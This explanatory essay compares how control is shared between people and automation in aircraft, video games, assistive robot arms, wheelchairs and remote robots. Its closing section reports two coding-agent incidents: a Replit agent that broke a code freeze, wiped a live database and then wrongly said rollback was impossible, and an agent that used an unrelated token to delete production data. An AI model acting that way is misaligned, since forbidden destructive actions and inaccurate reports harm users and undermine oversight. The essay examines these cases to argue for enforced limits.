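Pilots and automation had moved these two surfaces against each other before. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally triggered its go-around mode. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. Instead, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode and commanded a climb, and he pushed the column forward to descend to the glidepath. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from −5.3 degrees to about −12.3, its nose-up limit, while he used the elevators to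 push the nose down. The NTSB (1994) told the FAA that seven of the 271 people on board survived.

The crew at Nagoya could have stopped fighting the autopilot by disconnecting it, as the manual required. They took 40 seconds to do so after the captain noticed the mode, according to RVS's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reports that Japan's investigators blamed the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew and the airline's training. On a 737, the column switches are meant to stop the stabiliser from moving against the pilot in this way. Boeing kept that protection on the MAX but exempted MCAS from it.

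## Video games played jointly by a person and software

Researchers can ask people who share control of a video game with software what they think they are controlling, which was impossible with the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines pilots because they died in the crashes. In these games, the person and the software control the same character or car, little is at stake, and a researcher sitting beside the player can ask who made the last move. Many players answer incorrectly at least once, including some who chose how to divide control a few minutes earlier.

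### Giving some of the controls to software

In partial automation, the player works some of a game's controls while software works the others. *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation* (Cimolino, 2023) gives the example of the arcade game Space Invaders, in which a player who can press a button but can't use a joystick could fire while software moves the ship from side to side. Some commercial games offer this kind of help. Mario Kart 8 Deluxe can accelerate for the player, and the Bayonetta games have a mode in which the player picks the attack while the game moves the character and picks the enemy.

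Some players need software's help to play at all. In 2021, Gabriele Cimolino, Sussan Askari and Nicholas Graham tested partial automation with six people who had spinal cord injuries. Their two games, Dino Dash and Dozo Quest, used a pedalling machine for rehabilitation and had three inputs: movement, direction and action. Players controlled the inputs they could, and the software controlled the rest. One woman with partial paralysis in all four limbs chose directions with a joystick and triggered actions by biting on a switch. The machine's motor turned the pedals for her, so the software supplied the movement input.

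All six players could play both games, though their physical abilities differed widely, according to *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation*, a summary by the team's research group, EQUIS Lab. They liked being able to tailor the help to themselves. *Beyond Fun* (Cimolino, Askari and Graham, 2021) adds that the players thought rehabilitation games could help patients take an active part in their recovery. But the software's behaviour confused some players, who disliked what their character did by itself and tried to take control of the automated part. This led to a second study, which examined the confusion.

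### Two games with one button

For *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited ten adults who had played video games for less than 100 hours in their lives but wanted to play with friends or family. Each participant played two games for about 15 minutes apiece while thinking aloud, then was interviewed for about half an hour. The games logged every key the participants pressed, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

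Ninja Showdown is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which Sword beats Bomb, Bomb beats Dart and Dart beats Sword. The opponent shows his weapon before the player has to decide. The player can press the spacebar to make their ninja use the Sword; otherwise, the software uses either the Bomb or the Dart. A thought bubble beside the ninja shows which of those two is coming, and a speech bubble confirms the choice once it is final.

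In Spelunky, a character explores caves full of snakes and bats. The software does all the running, jumping and climbing. The player decides when the character uses an item by pressing the spacebar, and the software decides whether that item is a whip, a rope or a bomb. A thought bubble shows which item is ready. If none is, pressing the spacebar plays a recorded "Nah" or "Huh".

To prevent confusion, the researchers gave each game a tutorial on what the player controlled, in addition to the bubbles. They also used cards to practise the Ninja Showdown rules with each person, and read out a short explanation of what the spacebar did.

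### The cost of controlling only the Sword

Sharing Ninja Showdown with software makes it simpler to operate but harder to win. These are the results of each combination, from the player's side:

| Opponent's weapon | Player presses (Sword) | No press, software uses Bomb | No press, software uses Dart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Win | Tie | Loss |
| Dart | Loss | Win | Tie |
| Sword | Tie | Loss | Win |

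A player who controlled all three weapons could win every round, because the opponent shows his first. A player who controls only the Sword is sure of winning only against the Bomb. In the other two rows, winning depends on the software. If the opponent uses each weapon equally often, and the software has the winning weapon ready with probability q in those two rows, the share of rounds the player can win is

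(1 + 2q) / 3

If the software chose at random, q would be 1/2 and the player could win two thirds of the rounds. In a full session of 30 rounds, that means 20 wins instead of 30.

Cimolino and colleagues don't state what rule the software used to choose a weapon. The software sometimes chose the losing one, so q was less than 1. Such a choice shocked one player, perhaps because the researchers had told everyone that their character was "pretty smart".

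The thought bubble can prevent losses, but it can't raise the number of wins. Against a Sword, a player who sees that the Bomb is coming can press the spacebar and turn a loss into a tie. With random software, a player who never pressed it against a Sword would lose about five of the 30 rounds, and one who read the bubble correctly would lose none. The spacebar therefore lets the player veto the software's choice. One player, P6, was frustrated that she couldn't "rescue" her ninja from a bad choice and suggested adding a key to reject it. She realised only later that the spacebar already did this.

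### Believing in too much control, or too little

Nine of the ten players became confused about what they controlled in at least one of the games. Cimolino and colleagues call this automation confusion. Two of the errors they describe are over-attribution, in which players believe they control an action that they don't, and under-attribution, in which players believe they don't control an action that they do.

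P2 decided that the "b" key produced the Bomb. She pressed it, the software happened to use the Bomb, and she took this as proof. If the software picks the Bomb half the time, a key that does nothing will seem to work half the time. Similar coincidences led another player to believe that the left arrow produced the Bomb and the right arrow the Dart. In Spelunky, eight of the ten players wrongly thought at some point that the spacebar made the character jump or pick things up.

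P3 made both kinds of error in Ninja Showdown. She thought the spacebar produced the Bomb, and when a Sword appeared instead, she concluded that she couldn't control either ninja, though she had just made hers draw the Sword. Another time, she pressed the control key, saw a Sword in the opponent's hand and thought she was controlling him. In Spelunky she pressed the left side of the spacebar to send the character left and the right side to send it right. She knew that "spacebar is a spacebar", but the character sometimes went the way she wanted, so she never quite gave up the idea that the side mattered.

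P7 disliked having so little control and stopped trying to understand either game. In Ninja Showdown she pressed the spacebar constantly, believing that this always won, and often didn't notice when she lost. The Sword beats the Bomb, ties with the Sword and loses to the Dart, so if she used it every time against an opponent who used all three equally often, she would lose as many rounds as she won. Her part in the game was too small to be worth her attention, even though leaving a person in control of one part of a task is supposed to keep them attentive.

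The bubbles caused some of the confusion they were meant to prevent. Five players thought for a while that the bubble beside their own ninja predicted the opponent's attack, so they chose their response from it and didn't look at the weapon the opponent was already holding. In Spelunky, P2 couldn't make sense of the bubbles at all. She thought the spacebar always used the whip, but when she pressed it to kill a snake, the character threw a bomb. This resembles mode confusion in pilots, because the button's effect depended on a state she hadn't noticed.

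The players who understood the games best sometimes pressed the spacebar and sometimes held back. One player, P8, said that if she played again, she would watch what the character did by himself to find out whether her pressing had any effect. A player who presses all the time can't make that comparison. Anyone who shares a task with a machine probably also has to stop intervening for a moment to learn what it does alone, which is easier in a game than when driving on a motorway.

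Nine of the ten participants said they would rather have played without the automation. The researchers then let one of them, P9, try Spelunky without it. She sincerely wanted more control but couldn't yet have used it, because she couldn't jump across the first platforms and didn't know that bombs run out.

Ten people are too few to show how common these errors are. Nobody played a fully manual version first, so the study can't separate confusion about the automation from ordinary beginners' confusion. The interviewers also asked about actions that players couldn't control, which may have prompted some doubtful answers. Pressing a random key in a game does no harm, so players may test odd theories that a pilot coming in to land never would.

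Even so, the study has evidence that the accident reports lack. Investigators had to rely on interviews after the crash to reconstruct what the Asiana pilot had believed. Cimolino and colleagues heard many of the players' beliefs during play and could compare them with a log of the keys each player had pressed. The low stakes may even make the results more worrying, since players could check their theories as often as they liked and some still held on to false ones.

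### How people divide the controls when they can choose

The ten beginners had no say in what they controlled, but people with disabilities who play regularly often do, because they share the controls with a friend or relative. The Xbox, for example, lets them do this by treating two controllers as one. For *Shared Control for Game Accessibility*, Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people with experience of playing this way. Eight had been the main player, five had been the helper (the copilot) and six were accessibility experts, with some people in more than one role.

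Most of the players could work any single control with the right equipment but had difficulty working many at once or in quick succession. Players and their copilots usually agreed on a division before starting and gave each control to one person. Either the copilot took the controls the main player found hardest, or the main player kept the ones that mattered most in the game. One woman moved and fought while a family member pointed the camera at the enemies. Some pairs gave all the movement to one person and everything else to the other. Some families and children let both people use the same controls, but one expert warned that unclear responsibility leads to confusion and frustration.

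Ahmetovic and colleagues also described a software copilot and asked people what they would want from it. Nobody suggested letting it decide the overall strategy. One expert wondered what would stop it from firing off all the player's ammunition. Six people imagined a copilot that only followed instructions, while others would let it act on its own within agreed limits. A blind player wanted it to describe the scene and leave the choice of target to him. If it only told him when to shoot, he asked, "where's the fun in that?" He would still control the trigger but lack the information he needed to decide how to use it. These accounts of what people want are useful, but nobody in the study had used such a copilot.

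Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments*, built a software copilot and tested it with 13 people. The participants played Rocket League, in which cars try to knock a huge ball into a goal. Each person played one match of about five minutes with a human copilot, who was one of the researchers, and one with the software copilot, in varying order. The game controlled the opponent. Before the matches, each player decided who would control each of six actions, tried out the division and adjusted it, then kept it for both matches.

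| Action | Player only | Copilot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Accelerating | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Boosting (a short burst of speed) | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Braking | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Jumping | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Handbrake (for tight turns) | 2 | 11 | 0 |

Only three of these 78 choices were to share an action. Players preferred to assign each action entirely to themselves or to the software, and most kept the steering. Two kept only the steering, much like a driver using cruise control. People who found games harder tended to keep fewer actions, and those used to consoles or PCs tended to keep more.

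Players didn't always use the controls they kept. In the match with the human copilot, four of the five players who had kept the brake never used it. Another player used the boost once and then forgot it existed.

### Merging two sets of commands

The system that Mascetti and colleagues built, GamePals, works with an unmodified commercial game:

1. A program translates the buttons each person presses into game actions and discards any action that person doesn't control.
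2. Another program reads the state of the game, such as the position and speed of the ball and cars, and passes it to Nexto, a bot trained to play Rocket League at a superhuman level. A filter then discards every command from Nexto except those for the software's own actions.
3. An arbitrator merges the remaining commands. If both sides control the steering, accelerating or braking, it takes the average. If both control the jump, boost or handbrake, the action happens whenever either side asks for it.
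4. The arbitrator sends the result to the game through a virtual controller, which the game treats as a real one.

Averaging is the blending formula with a share of one half for each side, so the car goes straight if one side steers full left and the other full right. But for jumps, either side can cause one and neither can prevent it. If the arbitrator required input from both sides before a jump, each would have a veto instead. A designer who lets two parties share a yes-or-no action therefore has to decide whether each should be able to start it alone or to block it.

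One player shared the jump with the copilot in both matches, under identical settings. With the human copilot, the player made 22 of the 35 jumps, or 63 percent. With the software, the player made 4 of 76, or 5 percent, because the software was so active that it left the player little to do. The player preferred the match with the software, but said they would take over the jump themselves if they kept playing.

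### Playing with a person and playing with a bot

All 13 players completed both matches, and seven said they couldn't have played without a copilot. Seven preferred the human copilot, mostly because they liked being able to talk. Five preferred the software because they liked not needing another person or thought it played better. Ten said they would use the software at home.

| | Human copilot | Software copilot |
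|---|---|---|
| Average goals scored minus goals conceded | −0.38 | 0.08 |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 45 | 48 |

Neither difference was significant. The researchers had calculated that they needed 17 people for a good chance of detecting even a large effect, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They also ran no matches without a copilot, so they couldn't measure how much either copilot helped. Still, the superhuman bot did surprisingly little better than a person with moderate experience of the game. Skill with some of the controls may not matter much when someone else has the rest.

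One reason is that Nexto had learned to drive the whole car. The filter removed some of its commands, but Nexto still used tactics that beginners didn't know, such as jumping to turn or gain speed. One player was reversing towards a ball behind the car when Nexto made the car jump to spin it round. The player didn't understand the move, and the car landed facing the wrong way. Nexto could also track the ball when it was out of the player's view, so it sometimes made the car jump for no reason the player could see.

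The controls also affected one another. In one case, a player controlled the boost while the software controlled the steering. The player used up fuel boosting towards the ball, so the software steered away to a charging pad, and the player couldn't tell why the car was leaving the ball.

The software could counter a player even when the two shared no controls. One player held the accelerator while the software, which had the brake, slowed the car slightly, so the player didn't have sole control of the speed. The player was grateful for the help. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, pilots struggled against the software for control of the aircraft because each had a control that acted on the same motion.

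### Losing track of who did what

Six of the 13 players forgot who controlled an action or credited one to the wrong side, though they had chosen the division themselves. Four couldn't remember which actions were theirs, including one who was puzzled that the car kept jumping. A fifth praised a jump as their own when the software had made it. The sixth, who controlled the boost, blamed themselves for some of the software's mistakes and gave it all the credit when told that they were winning.

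Such mistakes happened with the human copilot too, so Mascetti and colleagues prefer the term "collaboration confusion". But the human copilot could clear up misunderstandings by talking. For example, he told one player that he had used the handbrake to turn the car faster. Players could also ask him to boost or jump, whereas with the software, one said, they "could only hope" it would act at the right moment.

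Several players wanted the software to show what it was about to do, for example with arrows on the screen or in speech. Such signals might help, but Ninja Showdown already had some, and half of its players misread them. Cimolino and colleagues suggest putting the signals into words, for example by having the ninja announce that she is about to use a Dart. They also suggest quizzing players during training to check their understanding. Neither team has tested these ideas.

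The two teams also differ on whether the player and the software should share any controls. Mascetti and colleagues cite the earlier study by Cimolino and colleagues as a reason to avoid overlap, but that study recommended more overlap, with the player able to do everything and the software acting only when the player fails to. Its games split the controls with no overlap and still confused nine people out of ten, so they provide no evidence that overlap is worse. In Rocket League, five of the six players who lost track of who controlled what shared no controls with the copilot. The numbers are too small to favour either design, but they show that players can forget a split with no overlap while they play, even if they chose it themselves.

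## Wheelchairs, robot arms and remote robots

Some Rocket League players left controls to software because they couldn't work them all at once. This problem is more severe for people who use an assistive robot arm. The arm can move its hand in three directions, turn it about three axes, and open or close its gripper, which makes seven movements. The user may have only a two-axis joystick or a few switches in a headrest, and can't control all seven movements at once with these, so the arm's designers have to decide how to divide the movements.

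### Control modes

The usual solution is for the user to drive one or two movements at a time and switch between sets of movements, called control modes. *LAMS* (2025) describes a common grouping, in which pressing one button steps through four modes:

| Mode | Joystick forwards or back | Joystick left or right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand forwards or back | Hand left or right |
| 2 | Hand up or down | Roll the hand |
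| 3 | Tilt the hand up or down | Turn the hand left or right |
| 4 | Open or close the gripper | – |

Controlling seven movements takes at least four modes with a two-axis joystick and seven with a one-axis control. If a button steps through m modes in a fixed order, switching from one mode to another takes m/2 presses on average, which is two presses with four modes and three and a half with seven. People who have the most difficulty pressing buttons therefore usually need the most presses.

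In this arrangement, the person controls every channel, though not all at the same time, and the machine controls none. The person can still confuse the modes. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that the main difficulties for 12 power wheelchair users were telling apart the two modes that turned the robot arm's wrist and judging depth.

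Switching also takes time. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed people who used a Kinova JACO arm every day and found that switching was a key problem, because of the time and mental effort it took. Even able-bodied users spent about 17.4 percent of their task time switching.

Better modes can save more than that. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a mode in which the user turns the gripper to point it and then drives it in that direction. In a user study with three tasks, their system cut completion times by 31 percent, mode switches by 33 percent and pauses by 41 percent. The drop in pauses suggests users also spent less time working out what to do next.

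### Letting the machine choose the mode

The machine can also reduce the burden by switching modes itself. Herlant and colleagues used a simple rule, switching to whichever mode would finish the task soonest, and found that it made users significantly more satisfied. *LAMS* uses a language model to choose the mode. But if the mode changes without a command from the user, the same push on the joystick moves the arm differently. Indirect mode changes like this have surprised pilots.

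Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, had the machine choose a mode only when the user pressed a button to request it. Their program doesn't look for the fastest mode. It looks for the one in which the user's next movement will reveal most about what they are reaching for, so that the robot can start helping sooner:

1. The program keeps a probability for each object that the user might want, and updates it as the user moves the arm.
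2. When the user asks for a mode, the program simulates a short push in both directions along each movement and recalculates the probabilities.
3. It scores each movement by how well it would separate the probabilities, then picks the mode whose movements have the highest total score.

Part of the score multiplies three numbers: the highest probability, the sum of the differences between all pairs of probabilities, and the gap between the top two. Suppose two cups stand at the same height, one to the left and one to the right. A push to the left might change their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. A push upwards leaves them equal, which gives 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0, so the program chooses a mode that moves the hand sideways. The rest of the score measures how fast the probabilities would keep separating if the push continued.

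The robot then blends its own command with the user's. Its share starts to rise when the most likely object has a probability of 1.2/n, where n is the number of objects, and reaches a maximum of 0.7 at 1.4/n. With five objects, these thresholds are 24 and 28 percent. If these probabilities are accurate, the robot can supply most of the command even when it is probably heading for the wrong object. In the experiment, its share averaged about 0.27.

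Eight people tried the system with a joystick and with head switches. Asking the robot to choose a mode significantly reduced button presses with the head switches. With the joystick, people switched modes by hand less often, but the presses needed to request help offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the feature and 94 of 96 without it, a difference that could be chance. Some people switched out of the suggested mode without ever moving the arm in it, so the choice of mode gave the robot no information.

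### When two safe commands average to a collision

Blending has a well-known weakness. As Trautman explains in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose a robot is moving forwards at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 2 m ahead, and has to be at least 0.8 m to one side to get past. The user steers left and the robot's planner steers right. With sideways speed first (left is negative) and forward speed second, their commands in metres per second are

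h = (−0.5, 1) and m = (0.5, 1)

Either command would put the robot 1 m to the side after two seconds, which is enough. Blending them equally gives

u = 0.5h + 0.5m = (0, 1)

and the robot drives straight into the obstacle.

Adjusting the shares barely helps. If the machine's share is a, the robot will be 2a − 1 metres to the right when it reaches the obstacle. It gets past only if a is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so either the person or the machine must have at least 90% of the control. Averaging is safe only if all the commands between the person's and the machine's are safe. This is usually true when a driver and a lane-keeping motor differ by a few degrees in an empty lane, but not when an obstacle stands between the two routes.

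Trautman's alternative, generalized shared control, considers several possible paths for the user, the robot and everything moving around them, and picks the most probable combination. In a much simplified example, the robot's planner gives a probability of 0.6 to passing on the right, 0.4 to passing on the left and 0 to going straight on. Judging by the user's command, the probability that they want to go left is 0.9, and right 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each direction gives 0.36 for left and 0.06 for right, so the robot follows the user's strong preference and goes left, even though its planner favored right.

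A simpler repair is to ignore any command from the user that looks unsafe. Trautman objects that the user may know something the robot doesn't. In one of his examples, a user hears that a lift is about to arrive and knows that the crowd in front of the robot will soon clear, but the safeguard blocks the user's command and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. Generalized shared control would also ignore the user, though, if the robot's model gave their route no probability at all. How much the user can affect what the robot does therefore depends on how good that model is. Trautman supports generalized shared control with theorems and thought experiments, and acknowledges that any real system has to approximate the probabilities because they are not known in advance.

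Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, set the shares according to how well the two commands agree. If θ is the angle between them, the machine's share is

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the commands point in opposite directions, the person gets almost all the control. In the example above, the commands are 53 degrees apart and the machine's share is 0.97. The robot passes safely on the right, but the user, who steered left, has almost no influence. If both steer more sharply, so that their commands are at right angles, each gets half the control and the robot hits the obstacle again. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still cause such collisions.

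They compared this rule with an equal blend and with takeover, in which the person has full control whenever they touch the controls. Fourteen able-bodied people operated a simulated robot arm, and 13 of them also operated a real one.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8% | 8% |
| Person alone | 44% | 35% |
| Equal blend | 44% | 64% |
| Share depends on agreement | 75% | 67% |
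| Takeover | 66% | 77% |

All three combinations did significantly better than the person alone on the real arm, but only the rule based on agreement did in simulation. The equal blend probably failed to do so in simulation because one task required people to keep moving against the robot's command, so the two commands largely cancelled out. Takeover avoids this problem because it never averages the commands. It did about as well as blending, which suggests that being able to correct the robot mattered more than controlling the arm at the same time as the robot.

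A system can also avoid the problem by letting the user's input change the planned route instead of the motor command. The planner then has to find a route around known obstacles. The wheelchair and the telepresence robot described next both work this way.

### A wheelchair that accepts corrections

In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a powered wheelchair that can drive itself to a destination. In its shared mode, the chair combines its planned path with the path implied by the user's joystick movements, giving the user's path more weight the more often they move the joystick. It then follows the combined path while avoiding obstacles its sensors detect.

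Twenty-one adults without impairments drove about 25 m down a narrow corridor, weaving between eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures that stood in for pedestrians. Each person did two runs in each mode.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average completion time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Joystick use | 61% | – | 14% |

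Both shared and manual control led to significantly fewer collisions than autonomous driving (p < 0.001 for each). The difference in collisions between shared and manual control was not significant (p = 0.126), so the study does not show that sharing control made the chair safer than driving it by hand. Shared control was significantly faster than manual control and involved much less use of the joystick, but it was no faster than autonomous driving.

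Still, the chair collided 158 times when it drove itself, almost four times per run, and occasional corrections from the rider cut that to 18. Riders were well placed to make these corrections because they could see the obstacles and would feel any crash. They also seem to have noticed how bad the autonomous mode was. On all three safety questions, the median rating was 4 out of 5 for manual and shared control, but only 1 or 2 for autonomous driving.

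However, everyone drove manually first, then autonomously, then with shared control. By the shared runs, they had practised on the course and watched the chair hit things. This may have taught them when to step in, which someone new to the chair wouldn't know. Five shared runs ended in a collision before the finish, compared with two in each of the other modes. Xu and colleagues left these runs out of the completion times. People who need a powered wheelchair might also use the joystick differently.

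### Adjusting the route or taking the controls

A telepresence robot carries a camera so that someone elsewhere can look around and move through a place. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a user wearing a virtual-reality headset to drive a simulated telepresence robot through a forest. With shared control, the robot always drove, but the user could shift its planned route to the left or right. With switching, the user pressed a button to steer directly, and the robot took over again when they stopped. Users could adjust the speed with both methods.

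The robot could not detect pools of toxic waste along the path, so the user had to steer it away from them. The controls had a one-second delay to imitate a slow connection. In the first experiment, 20 people only had to drive, and could see the contamination as a green glow. In the second, another 20 people also had to spot animals, and a Geiger counter sound replaced the glow.

| | Driving only: shared | Driving only: switching | With animals: shared | With animals: switching |
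|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0–100) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Radiation exposure score | 55.4 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 287 s | 324 s | 335 s |
| Rated feeling of control | 5.30 | 5.10 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| People who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

None of the differences in workload, exposure, time or feeling of control was significant. Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data were about three to six times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, given the effect sizes that the test assumed. This is moderate evidence that the two methods work about equally well, and is more informative than the lack of a significant difference alone. But 12 of the 52 people recruited could not finish both drives without taking off the headset, so the results leave out those who coped worst with it.

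People who preferred switching often said they felt more in control, while those who preferred shared control said it took less effort. In an earlier version of the shared system, the robot went back to its own route as soon as the user stopped influencing it, and people described "fighting against the robot". The new version keeps the user's change in the plan for longer.

The similar results make sense because both methods gave people the same information and a way to keep the robot out of the waste. However, the researchers had told everyone what the robot couldn't detect, so the study shows how well people correct a weakness they already know about, but not whether either method helps them discover one.

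### Giving instructions instead of steering

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) divides control of a sidewalk delivery robot between the robot, which handles the detailed movement, and a remote operator, who gives high-level instructions when the robot gets into difficulty. The operator can type a command such as "slow down", draw a rough path on the camera picture, or set an arrow that shows direction and speed. A model trained on recordings of human operators turns the instruction into a path for the next few seconds. The operator can also take over completely with a joystick.

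This arrangement is meant to reduce the operator's workload. Ma and colleagues measured workload as time spent controlling the robot and did not ask operators how demanding the work felt. Their main comparison used recorded video from 29 difficult scenarios, and a program, not a person, determined when the robot needed help. The figures below assume that a full takeover lasts two seconds.

| How the person helps | Share of time under human control | Interventions per minute |
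|---|---|---|
| Full takeover only | 22.4% | 7 |
| Typed instructions | 12.5% | 10 |
| Arrow | 9.1% | 9 |
| Drawn path | 7.7% | 9 |

Typed instructions cut the operator's time by 44 percent. *AURA*'s abstract calls this a 44 percent reduction in the frequency of takeovers, but the detailed results show that the number of separate interventions rose. Each one was shorter, which left more time in which the robot could need help again. Operators may not feel that they have less work if they are interrupted more often, even if they spend less time controlling the robot.

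Ma and colleagues also tested the robot on 16 real routes totaling about 2.8 km. A person controlled it for 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 17 percent for three other navigation systems. But they report 17 emergency interventions per 100 m. At about walking pace, each intervention would have lasted roughly a tenth of a second, which is implausibly short, so at least one of these figures probably measures something else.

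More importantly for oversight, the video test did not require anyone to notice that the robot was going wrong. The judging program checked every frame and could compare the robot's path with the one a human operator had taken, but a real operator has neither advantage. If the robot needs help less than 2 percent of the time, the operator spends the rest watching, which is the dull job that dividing a task is supposed to avoid.

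### Why some people prefer to do it themselves

People do not always prefer the faster way to control a robot arm. Styler and colleagues had 12 power wheelchair users do kitchen tasks with one, such as getting a drink and making popcorn. In the assisted version, users moved the arm close to an object with a joystick and could then tap a circle on a touchscreen to have the robot do the precise part, such as grasping a handle. This was generally faster than controlling the whole movement manually, and users rated the workload as lower. Yet six preferred the assisted version, five preferred manual control and one had no preference. Everyone used the assisted version first in each task, so they had more practice by the time they tried manual control, which may have made manual control seem easier.

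Zhou and colleagues found a similar preference in a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms. With assistance, he completed tasks on the real arm in 15.5 percent less time and succeeded just as often. But he ranked manual control first and rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 37 to 44 for the assisted methods. Zhou and colleagues had not trained him with the assistance or told him which method was active, so he had to work out how the arm would respond to his commands as he used it. This may explain why the assisted methods felt harder. He might come to prefer them with practice, but results from one person aren't enough to tell.

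Such preferences matter for their own sake, because an assistive arm is meant to help its user live as they wish. They are weaker evidence about oversight, since people can feel in control without knowing what the machine is doing. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people controlled two robot arms remotely. Ten controlled both arms throughout. For the other 20, the robot could take over one arm partway through the task while the person kept control of the other, a division by channel. A message on the screen announced each takeover, and the handle for that arm began to move by itself.

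Some people were concentrating so hard on the camera picture that they missed the messages, and minor conflicts over control followed. But the two assisted groups rated their overall control at 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, higher than the manual group's 5.8. Liang and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings, and each group had only ten people. The assisted groups may have given higher ratings because the task went better with help. To find out whether people know which arm they control, researchers would have to ask them during the task, as Cimolino and colleagues did with their players.

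## A deleted production database and the limits set on coding agents

In the cars, aircraft, games and robots described so far, hardware or software limited which controls the machine could operate. GamePals, for example, discarded the bot's commands for actions that only the player controlled. Coding agents write software and run commands on a computer. Their users often reserve part of the work by telling the agent not to do it, which is a weaker limit. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit violated such an instruction and deleted its user's live database.

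### The Replit incident

Replit lets people build and host software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr's account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped the production database, which held the live data. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

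The agent could do this because the app used the same database for testing and live use. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases and that the agent had no access to the live data, when in fact it had full access. He was wrong about how control was divided, as the Asiana pilot had been about the thrust.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", Fortune (2025) reports. It also told him it had destroyed every version of the database and he couldn't roll it back. But the rollback worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He almost didn't try because he relied on the agent to tell him whether it would work, and the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Its statement that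 it panicked deserves the same caution as its statement about the rollback, since it generated both after the event.

Most of these details come from Lemkin and his screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main one, that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called the deletion "unacceptable".

Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss the work without the agent changing any code. Separate databases would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did. The planning mode is a weaker remedy because it only helps while the user stays in it. SaaStr also doubted that it would enforce a real code freeze. Lemkin had complained on 20 July that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke his again.

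According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can usually read the live data, but only through a read-only copy. A person can still edit the live data by hand after switching on editing.

### A similar deletion in 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system meant for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too.

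Nobody had given the agent permission to delete anything. It found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete volumes at Railway, the company hosting his data. His setup included written rules against guessing and against running destructive commands unasked. He concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

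Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered Crane's whole account, the broadest of several levels. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. In either case, Crane didn't know how much access the token gave.

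Railway recovered all the data, though Crane had already restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The change follows the same principle as the repaired MCAS, which can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter.

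### Limits by instruction and by enforcement

Lemkin and Crane had each reserved a channel by telling the agent not to act on it. In the notation used earlier, the agent's share of that channel stayed at 0 only as long as the agent complied. An enforced limit keeps the share at 0 by blocking the agent's commands on that channel, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Agents follow most instructions, which makes it easy to trust an instructed limit too much. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule each time the rule matters, and that each occasion is independent. Over 500 occasions, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is

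1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the rule protects something that nobody can restore, 39 percent is far too high.

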